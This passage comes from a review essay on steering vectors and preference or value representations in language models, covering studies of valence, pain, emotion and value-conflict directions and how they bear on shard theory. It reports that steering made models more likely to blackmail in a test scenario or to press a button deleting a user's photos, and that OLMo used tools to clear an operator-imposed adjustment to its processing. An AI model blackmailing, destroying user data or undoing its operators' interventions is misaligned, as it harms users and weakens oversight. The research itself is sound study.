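In Qwen-3.5-122B the probe predicted preferences better than in Gemma, but steering with the vector barely changed the model's choices. The largest swing across six layers was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Raising the strength to many times the highest usable in Gemma never produced a swing of more than 17 points. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen passes each token through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer at a single layer. So far, though, the evidence that a preference vector controls choice comes only from Gemma. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the probes also failed to transfer between the assistant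 and the sadist. The assistant probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist probe's predictions had one of +0.05 with the assistant's.

Even in Gemma, other directions besides the vector track preferences. The researchers deleted the vector from the recorded activations, trained a new probe on what was left, then repeated the process with each new probe's direction. Each new probe was at right angles to the earlier ones, yet predicted the utilities of new tasks nearly as well as the first. But the probes trained after the first deletion were much worse at predicting preferences on unfamiliar topics, so most of them had probably learned facts about particular topics. The second direction still predicted the preferences of other characters almost as well as the first, with a typical correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the first.

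Deleting the preference vector while Gemma was running left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, even at the layer where steering works best. Deleting a random direction changed more of them. So the vector can drive Gemma's choices, but they don't seem to depend on it. The researchers explain this by saying that many directions contribute to the choices. Deleting one direction out of 5,376 may also be too small a change to matter. Williams calls the study the strongest evidence so far of a common scale of value that drives a language model's choices, but concludes from the deletion result that the vector is at most part of the mechanism.

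### Two meaningless zones

The preference vector came from the model's choices, so we would expect it to be related to them. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, started instead from valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. They had another model write short first-person passages about four pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread and frustration. Their steering vector is the average activation on the pleasant passages minus the average on the unpleasant ones, with the main directions of variation in neutral text removed.

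The model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about its present experience on every visit. Berg and Kaiser steered it only during visits to one of the zones. They then turned steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. The model tended to choose the steered zone if the steering had been positive and avoid it if the steering had been negative.

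This could be entirely due to the words. Under negative steering, the model OLMo-2-32B wrote about oppressive silence and flickering lights, and nobody needs a motive to explain why it then picked the other zone. To exclude this explanation, Berg and Kaiser used a fixed-text design:

1. The model writes all twelve passages without steering.
2. It processes this finished text again from the start. The experimenters add the vector only at the tokens that belong to visits to one zone.
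3. They switch steering off and ask the model to choose.
4. They compare its choice with the choice it makes after processing the same text without any steering.

The text is now identical in both conditions, and only the model's stored activations differ. As a transformer processes text, it saves two lists of numbers for each token at each layer, called keys and values (the name has nothing to do with valuing), which make information about earlier tokens available to later ones. Steering changes these saved numbers, and the changes are still there when the model chooses, even though steering has been switched off.

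The measure is the log-probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name. In one session with OLMo, positive steering raised it from 1.78 to 3.53. If those two names were the only possible answers, the probability of choosing the steered zone would have risen from 86% to 97%. Over 160 sessions, the effect grew steadily with steering strength and reversed when the steering was negative. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

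### Controls and results by model

Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid. If steering only made a zone's name a more likely answer, it would raise the name's log-odds on both the "continue" and "avoid" questions. If steering made the zone more attractive, it would raise the log-odds for "continue" and lower them for "avoid". Half the difference between the two measures only the second effect. For example, if the first effect adds 1 to both, and the second adds 2 to "continue" and subtracts 2 from "avoid", the totals are 3 and −1, and half the difference is 2.

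Another experiment shows why this check is worthwhile. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B with a vector for pain and offered it two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other turned on a desk lamp. The steered model chose the deletion button 83% of the time, and the unsteered model never did. The vector seems to have drawn the model towards the harmful button whatever the question was, rather than giving it a new preference. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, across four such pairs, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. It never named the harmful button as better and the harmless one as worse.

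The zone choices mostly pass the same check.

| Model | "Continue" question alone | Both questions combined |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-3.1-8B | Clear effect | Stronger than all 24 random directions |
| Qwen3-32B | Weak or absent | Stronger than all 24, but only because of the "avoid" question |
| Gemma-3-27B | Weak or absent | Stronger than all 24, but shrinks at the highest strengths |

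Gemma, the only model the preference vector could steer, is one of the two weakest here. It tended to disfavor a zone after any strong steering, even in random directions.

As a stricter control, Berg and Kaiser made vectors for three contrasts unrelated to valence (indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow), using much the same method as for the valence vector. In the five models with a clear valence effect, these vectors affected the choice of zone less. Some shifted it in the same direction whether they were added or subtracted, which looks like a general aversion to being steered. Only the valence vector had a clear effect that reversed when it was subtracted instead of added.

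The model also did not simply forget one of the zones. When asked to repeat a passage word for word, most of the models were about as accurate after strong steering as after none, although Gemma and Mistral got worse. Without the passages, when each visit consisted of only the zone's name and an empty reply, the valence vector still beat every random direction in all the models except Gemma.

These controls show that something related to valence affects the choice. They don't include a competing vector, such as one for well-made versus badly made products or for high versus low prices. People can choose the better of two hotels without feeling anything about either, and a vector for quality might change the choice of zone just as well.

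### Somebody else's visit

Berg and Kaiser asked whose state the vector represents. They rewrote the passages so that a woman called Maya, rather than the model, visited the zones, and steered the model while it processed the passages about her visits to one zone. Then they asked the model where *it* would like to go. In OLMo, steering during Maya's visits affected the model's choice 1.08 times as much as steering during its own visits. The ratio was 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. These ratios ranged from 0.64 to 1.22 depending on the wording of the question, but steering during the model's own visits did not have a consistently larger effect in any model.

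When the model and Maya both visited the zones in the same conversation, steering Maya's visits had a modestly smaller effect on the model's own choice than steering the model's visits did, 80% to 88% as large in the two models tested. Predictions about where Maya would go moved more when the researchers steered her visits than when they steered the model's. OLMo showed the same pattern with random directions, so it may just attend more to whoever is choosing. When the researchers asked about Sam, who had never been to either zone, steering shifted the model's predictions of Sam's choice at least as much as it shifted the model's own choice.

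A simple formula helps to show what this means. Let g be how good each zone seems and w how much that matters to the choice. Then

log-odds of the steered zone = w × (g_steered − g_other)

If the vector raises g for one zone, it should change the model's predictions of everyone's choices in the same way, including Sam's, just as a good restaurant review changes what we expect of people who have never eaten there. If the vector instead creates a desire in the model to return to a place where it felt good, there is little reason for that desire to affect predictions about Sam, or for Maya's visits to create it as easily as the model's own. The desire account could still hold if the model assumes that everyone shares its tastes, as people often do, but the belief account doesn't need this extra assumption.

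Berg and Kaiser conclude that steering mostly attaches a value to the zone, and that this value influences whoever is choosing. They compare it to experiments in which an animal comes to prefer a place where it has felt good. The comparison is imperfect because the animal that chooses must be the one that felt good. The zone result is therefore better evidence of a belief that the zone is good than of a new motive. This belief would have no effect unless the model already tended to choose good places. That tendency may well be a motive, but the vector relies on it without changing it.

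Anthropic's study of emotion concepts, by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, provides similar evidence. They used short stories to make vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Berg and Kaiser, the study showed that these representations predict and causally influence the model's preferences. Williams reports that the main axis of variation among the vectors correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. But the study found no special set of representations for the assistant's own emotions. The model uses the same ones for the assistant, the user and characters in a story.

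Pleasantness also doesn't explain some of the behaviour that these vectors change. Steering with "desperate" made Claude more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario, while "happy" and "sad" both made it less likely to. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the model represents emotion concepts and that these influence its behaviour. This is close to the sceptic's account, although they call what they found "functional emotions".

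### Where the link to choice comes from

If the vector changes g, we should look for a motive in w. Berg and Kaiser have some evidence about how training affects w, because the developers of OLMo-2-32B published the model at several stages of training. They first trained it to predict text, then to imitate good answers. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

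Berg and Kaiser gave all four versions the same conversations and the same steering. The valence vector hardly affected the choice of zone in the first version. It had a small effect after the model learned to imitate good answers, and nearly its full effect after preference optimisation. The final stage of training slightly reduced the effect. Vectors made separately from each version pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with cosines above 0.995, so the representation of valence itself barely changed. In terms of the formula, the first version could already represent how good a zone was, and training on preferences taught the model to choose accordingly.

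This fits shard theory better than any of the steering results do. The theory traces an agent's values to what training reinforced, and here the direction starts to influence choices when training begins to favour some answers over others. Berg and Kaiser suggest a similar mechanism, in which the model learns that positive representations go with preferred answers. The Bayesian account, on which a model learns its concepts while learning to predict text, explains why the direction exists so early, but it explains less about why the direction only influences choices later.

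However, the first version of OLMo may have failed to connect the question with the descriptions of the zones, rather than lacked a preference between them. It had never learned to answer questions in a chat, and even openly pleasant or unpleasant descriptions had little effect on its answers. One could test this by asking each version which zone *sounds* more pleasant. If the first version can answer that but still chooses between the zones at random, preference optimisation probably added a preference. If it can't, that stage may only have taught it to use information it already had.

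Andy Han and colleagues found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning, in a study that Williams describes. They trained Qwen3-4B on text mazes where one emoji earned a reward and another a penalty. After training, the directions for the two outcomes were nearly opposite. Adding the penalty vector while the model worked on unrelated problems made it express doubt about its answers and refuse more requests. The vector had the same effects on a copy of the model that hadn't been trained on mazes, so the training seems to have linked the two emojis to an axis that already existed. Han and colleagues think this axis represents how well things are going relative to the model's goals. Williams objects that such an estimate needn't involve any feeling, since a cool-headed chess player can follow the state of a game without much pleasure or displeasure. The estimate needn't be a motive either,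 since a player can know they are losing without wanting to win.

### Removing an imposed state

In addition to the zone choice, which takes one word, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a chance to act on the steering itself. They told it that an operator was applying an unspecified "adjustment" to its processing, let it write two replies under the steering, and then offered it tools. One tool applied the adjustment to its next reply and another cleared it. From the second offer onwards, they imposed the steering again unless the model used a tool.

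| Steering | Turns on which the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | About 35% |
| Negative, half strength | About 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random directions | About 7% |

The model applied the full-strength positive vector to itself in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had experienced no steering. That difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show a matching tendency to choose positive steering.

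Removing the steering is closer to what a motive should produce than choosing a zone is. The model had to do something other than pick a name, nobody told it what the steering did, and the effect depended on the steering's sign and strength. In one conversation, the model removed the steering and denied having any experiences in the same reply, so it wasn't just following through on a complaint.

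But unlike the zone experiments, this one left the steering on while the model was deciding. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the altered text from that of the hidden activations. A vector made from passages about frustration and dread may bring up the idea that something has gone wrong, which is when people reset a system. The wedding vector made GPT-2-XL write about weddings in much the same way. The random directions don't carry the idea that something has gone wrong, so they don't test this explanation. A vector for "malfunction" with nothing unpleasant about it would test it, as would swapping the tools so that the one called "reset" keeps the steering on.

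Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the procedure with their pain vector, which they had built to exclude what pain shares with fear and other negative emotions. OLMo cleared it on 2% to 5% of turns, less often than the 7% to 9% for random directions. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B never called the tool in about 1,400 turns steered with the pain vector, even though Llama's output described "a crushing, oppressive force". Their button experiment also gave no evidence that the model sought relief. Qwen2.5-32B chose a button that would relieve its pain over one that did nothing 56% of the time under the pain vector and 86% of the time without it.

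They suggest that pain may produce passivity, as inescapable shocks do in animals. That could be right, but it makes the motive account hard to test, since both clearing the steering and leaving it alone would then count as signs of an unpleasant state. On a simpler reading, the two vectors evoke different ideas. The pain vector makes models write that they are worthless and have failed, and someone writing that has less reason to press a reset button than someone whose equipment is malfunctioning.

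## Whether steering finds separate, context-dependent values

A direction that represents how good an option is for the model still isn't a shard in the strong sense. Gemma's preference vector might act on the sum of several context-dependent values, or it might act on the only value scale the model has.

### What adding a vector everywhere leaves out

Most steering experiments add the same vector whatever the situation, so the experimenter, rather than the situation, decides when the direction is active. Take the baby with a juice shard and a candy shard, and suppose that its log-odds of choosing juice over candy are

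J − C

where J and C are the activities of the two shards. In the kitchen J is 3 and C is 1. In the park J is 0 and C is 2. A second baby has no separate shards, only a single number D for how much better juice is than candy, which is 2 in the kitchen and −2 in the park. The two babies behave identically. An experimenter now adds 3 to J in the first baby and to D in the second, or sets J and D to zero. The table gives the probability of choosing juice.

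| Intervention | Two shards, kitchen | Two shards, park | One scale, kitchen | One scale, park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Add 3 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Set to zero | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding to the number gives the same result in both babies, and would at any strength. It even makes the first baby choose juice in the park, where its juice shard is normally inactive. Setting the number to zero shows the difference between them, because the first baby changes its choice only where the juice shard was active, while the second baby loses its preference everywhere.

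Successful steering isn't enough evidence that a network has separate values. The direction used to steer for a value should also be more active, without any steering, in situations where that value is supposed to matter. Removing the direction should weaken the behaviour in those situations and make little difference elsewhere. When two values favour different options, weakening the direction for one should lead the network to choose the option favoured by the other.

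A direction can fail the removal test because the network has other copies of the same information, which may be why deleting the preference vector left nearly all of Gemma's choices unchanged. But if so, nobody has found the part of the network that the choices depend on.

### Twenty values around a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone), have compatible aims. Values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) examines whether steering vectors for these values have the same arrangement inside language models.

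They used a version of the circle with 20 values and assembled 26,428 examples, nearly all from a collection of arguments that annotators had labelled with the values behind them. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it. Language models wrote most of the neutral answers, and a manual check of 100 generated examples found 89 of them valid. The test of the arrangement went as follows:

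1. Make a steering vector for each value from a sample of 200 examples, with a tenth held back for testing.
2. Subtract the average of all 20 vectors from each one, to remove what they have in common.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the vectors in each of the 190 pairs.
4. Compare these cosines with the ones the circle predicts.

Neighbours on the circle are 18 degrees apart, so two values k steps apart should have a cosine of

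cos(18° × k)

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

The researchers compared seven steering methods. Four start from how the model's activations differ between the two kinds of answer. Sparse activation steering, for example, works like contrastive activation addition but on the features of a sparse autoencoder. The other three search for a change that makes the model more likely to output the value's answer. In the table, "match" is the rank correlation between the measured and predicted cosines. "Gain" is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model picked the value's answer over the neutral one. Both models are base models, trained only to predict text.

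| Method | Guided by | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Match, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activation steering | Activations | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Contrastive activation addition | Activations | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | Output | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
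| OPT | Output | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | Output | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

In Qwen, OPT steered about as well as sparse activation steering, but its vectors hardly matched the circle. The comparison is less even in Llama, where three of the four activation-based methods also steered far better than the rest.

Abootorabi and colleagues explain the difference by what each method requires of a vector. An average of activation differences reflects how the model represents texts that express a value. A search for a vector that changes the output can stop at any direction that produces the right answer, and a space of thousands of dimensions may contain many such directions. Like the vector that gave the gridworld agent a favourite route, a direction found this way needn't correspond to anything the network was already using. An experimenter could therefore successfully steer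 a model towards each of the 20 values without having found 20 values in it or any relations between them.

### Steering one value and testing another

If the vectors capture how values relate, steering towards achievement should help the model more on power, its neighbour on the circle, than on universalism. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of 20 values and tested the model on the other 19, which gave 380 pairs. They subtracted the average effect of the steering vector and the average effect on the tested value from each pair's result, then averaged the remainders across all pairs at the same distance around the circle.

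In Qwen, the rank correlation between closeness on the circle and benefit was 0.33 to 0.83 for the activation-based methods and 0.08 to 0.20 for the output-based ones. In Llama, it was 0.43 to 0.99 for the activation-based methods and negative for the output-based ones. Across both models and all seven methods, a better match with the circle was correlated with transfer that fitted it better (0.84). But steering success predicted the transfer's fit nearly as well (0.78).

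The paper describes steering as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but it subtracts the average effect from each value's score, so a value can look suppressed even when the model chooses it more often than before. For example, if steering towards achievement makes the model choose power's answers 8 points more often and universalism's answers 2 points more often, and the average effect is 5 points, power scores +3 and universalism scores −3.

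A more basic problem with using this test to look for shards is that it never set two values against each other in one choice. Every question offered one answer that expressed a value and one that was neutral about it. The test therefore shows how the effects of steering spread, but it doesn't show that values compete.

### What the circle is evidence for

A correlation of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the cosines unexplained, though questionnaires given to people also recover the circle only approximately. The published p-value, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because it assumes the 190 pairs are independent, when they come from only 20 vectors. Many of the arguments also have several labels, so the vectors for neighbouring values could be alike because their examples overlap. When the researchers used a sample in which about half the examples had a single label,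 the correlation for sparse activation steering in Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31. That was still well above the correlations for the output-based methods, and the general pattern also held with new examples and complete paraphrases.

So the pattern is probably real, but a model could learn it from how people write about values, without being motivated by those values. Someone who defends tradition is likely to mention security and obedience in the same passage, and a network has to learn such associations to predict text well.

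The effect of further training supports this explanation. In the version of Qwen3.5-9B tuned to follow instructions, the match dropped from 0.51 to 0.33 for sparse activation steering and from 0.46 to 0.24 for contrastive activation addition. If the vectors were values built by feedback, the training stage that uses feedback should have made their structure clearer, or at least no less clear. A shard theorist could reply that a chatbot's training rewards different things from a human life, so we shouldn't expect its values to form Schwartz's circle. That is fair, but it also means the circle is the wrong test for the values the model got from that training.

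*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* also finds the circle, in the components that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses both for values it expresses unprompted and for values it has been told to express. Some of these shared neurons affect what the model writes, so the structure has some effect on its output. But a model has to know what a value means to express it on request, so we would expect to find the circle in these shared components if it reflected knowledge of what values mean.

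### When values conflict

Language models behave as if different values mattered in different situations. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with how they handled concrete dilemmas. Benevolence and tradition had higher priority in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire in all ten models, and power and conformity had lower priority in nine. The researchers also asked each model to argue for or against the side that a value favoured. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, support for the value was highest when the model argued for that side and lowest when it argued against it. Context-activated values would produce such shifts, but so would a model that writes whatever its role calls for.

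Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked inside the network for what decides these conflicts. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other, such as honesty and helpfulness when a user wants a glowing review of a café they have never visited. Another model scored how well each response preserved each value, from 0 to 100, and the difference between the two scores was the outcome to predict. In the simplest version of their model, the predicted margin of value i over value j is

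(λ_i − λ_j) × z

where z is the activity along a single axis for this request and response, and λ is a fixed number for each value. Suppose that λ is 0.4 for harmlessness, 0.3 for honesty and −0.4 for helpfulness. When z is 2, harmlessness beats helpfulness by 1.6 and honesty beats it by 1.4. When z is −2, both results reverse. The margin between harmlessness and honesty is only 0.2 either way, so this axis has little to say about conflicts between those two.

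The single axis predicted conflicts that were not used to construct it. Its average score was between 0.69 and 0.81 in five models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a second axis helped little in the two models where Che and Wu tried it. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering with vectors built only from other conflicts shifted the margin between two values by 43 points on average, compared with 59 points for vectors fitted to the conflict itself and 3 for random vectors.

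Data on honesty against helpfulness helped to predict privacy against autonomy, which shouldn't happen if each value had its own direction, unrelated to the others. The results suggest a broad contrast between giving users what they ask for and protecting something else. Most of the predictive power remained in Qwen2.5-7B after Che and Wu removed a refusal direction, so this contrast isn't just a tendency to refuse.

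The axis did worse on conflicts between two protective values. In two of the models, the direction that predicted choices between fairness and privacy had almost nothing in common with the axis. Something else must decide those cases, and it could include separate values. The experiments can't show whether it does, because Che and Wu steered by clamping activity along a direction at every token, which overrides whatever the situation would have activated. They say they haven't identified the mechanism the model normally uses.

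### Removing part of a preference for waiting

Activation patching comes closer to a removal test. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which had to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They treat the value of a reward r after a delay t as

V = λ(t) × r

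where λ(t) is now the weight the agent gives to that delay. An agent that cares little about waiting has a λ that falls slowly. In answers to a standard questionnaire, language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do.

The researchers replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a contrasting prompt to find what the choice depends on. The attention module at layer 24 had the largest effect, and several other methods also pointed to the later half of the network. This reveals more about the unsteered model than adding a vector does, because the choice changed when a component stopped carrying its usual information.

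But replacing the output of the attention module at layer 24 may have removed information about time rather than a preference for waiting. That module also helped the model classify time horizons, which requires no preference, and many of the same layers contained information about how reliable a chain of reasoning had been. The steering results are ambiguous in the same way. The best vector multiplied the odds of the long-term option by about 3.4, but in open-ended answers it shifted the model from discussing triage to discussing strategy, which a vector for the concept of the long term would also do. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, while a probe could read the preference best later, at layer 26.

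The researchers also checked whether the model's choices served a stated goal. They set a deadline for having the money and offered either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The model still picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. An agent that valued having money by the deadline should have done better, although a small model may just reason badly. Several frontier models chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

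### Directions that change their meaning

To check that a direction is active in the right situations, researchers have to assume it encodes the same thing in all of them. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that this assumption can be false. They trained a classifier to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, using Gemma-3-27B's activations at the word "Yes" or "No". The training data included a prompt telling the model to give the opposite of every true answer, so the classifier would track truth rather than what the model was about to say.

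Lampinen and colleagues then had Gemma process a scripted conversation in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. Afterwards the classifier rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while its ratings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the ratings flipped back and forth with the side Gemma was taking. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. They think the model reorganises its representations to suit the role it is playing, rather than changing what it believes.

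The effect of steering could also reverse. A direction that made "yes" more likely in an empty conversation made "no" more likely on chakra questions after the chakra conversation, but it kept its usual effect in the conversation about consciousness. The researchers tested few conversations. The steering direction, read just before the answer, also differed from the one used for the ratings, so the result doesn't show that the flipped ratings themselves affected behaviour.

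The reversal matters for shard theory because low activity along an honesty direction might mean either that honesty no longer influences the model's behavior or that the direction no longer encodes honesty. To show that a value has switched off, researchers would need to check what the direction encodes in the new context. The reversal itself is not good evidence for shards, because shard theory holds that a shard should gain or lose influence as the situation changes, and here the direction's link to truth reverses when the model's role changes.

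Finding two directions that researchers can steer separately doesn't show that a model has two values either. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report that the judgement that a request is harmful and the disposition to refuse it have different directions. Steering along the harmfulness direction can change the judgement, while steering along the refusal direction tends to change the response without changing the judgement. Neither is an aversion to harm by itself. If the model has such an aversion, it presumably involves the connection between the judgement and the disposition to refuse, which counting directions would miss.

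### One scale or many values

Other work also points to a general scale. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-8B that separates text from before and after the model has met a success criterion, with a score above 0.95 on 25 criteria that the researchers hadn't used to construct it. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), an axis from judgements about value statements also shifted a model's sentiment ratings of news headlines. Gemma's preference vector steered the choices of several characters with different tastes. The game-playing agents give mixed evidence. The cheese and top-right vectors worked side by side in the maze, but the Heist agent used the same channels for every kind of object.

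A general scale doesn't refute shard theory, because an agent with several values still has to compare its options somehow. Each shard could contribute to a common total,

total for an option = g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + g₃u₃ + …

where u is how strongly a value favours the option and g is how active that value is in the present situation. A vector that raised the total would control almost any choice, whichever values were active, much as the preference vector does in Gemma. But the same vector would work equally well in a model that makes one overall judgement of how well an option suits the situation, with no separate values behind it. Shard theory in the strong sense depends on the separate terms, and these studies mostly measure or change the total.

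For language models, the evidence currently favors a general scale over many separate values. If there is a general scale, a direction should carry over to new conflicts and new characters. That prediction could easily have failed, but it mostly held. The evidence for many values comes largely from vectors that may only represent what the values mean. Conflicts between protective values are the most promising place to look for something beyond the general scale, because it explains them worst.

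Fairness and privacy would make a good test case. Researchers could find a direction for privacy, check that it becomes more active when ordinary requests involve personal information, and remove it. If privacy is a separate value, the model should then favor privacy less often when it conflicts with fairness or helpfulness, but its choices between fairness and helpfulness should stay the same. The model should also still correctly identify which details in a request are private, to rule out the possibility that its choices changed because it could no longer recognize private information.
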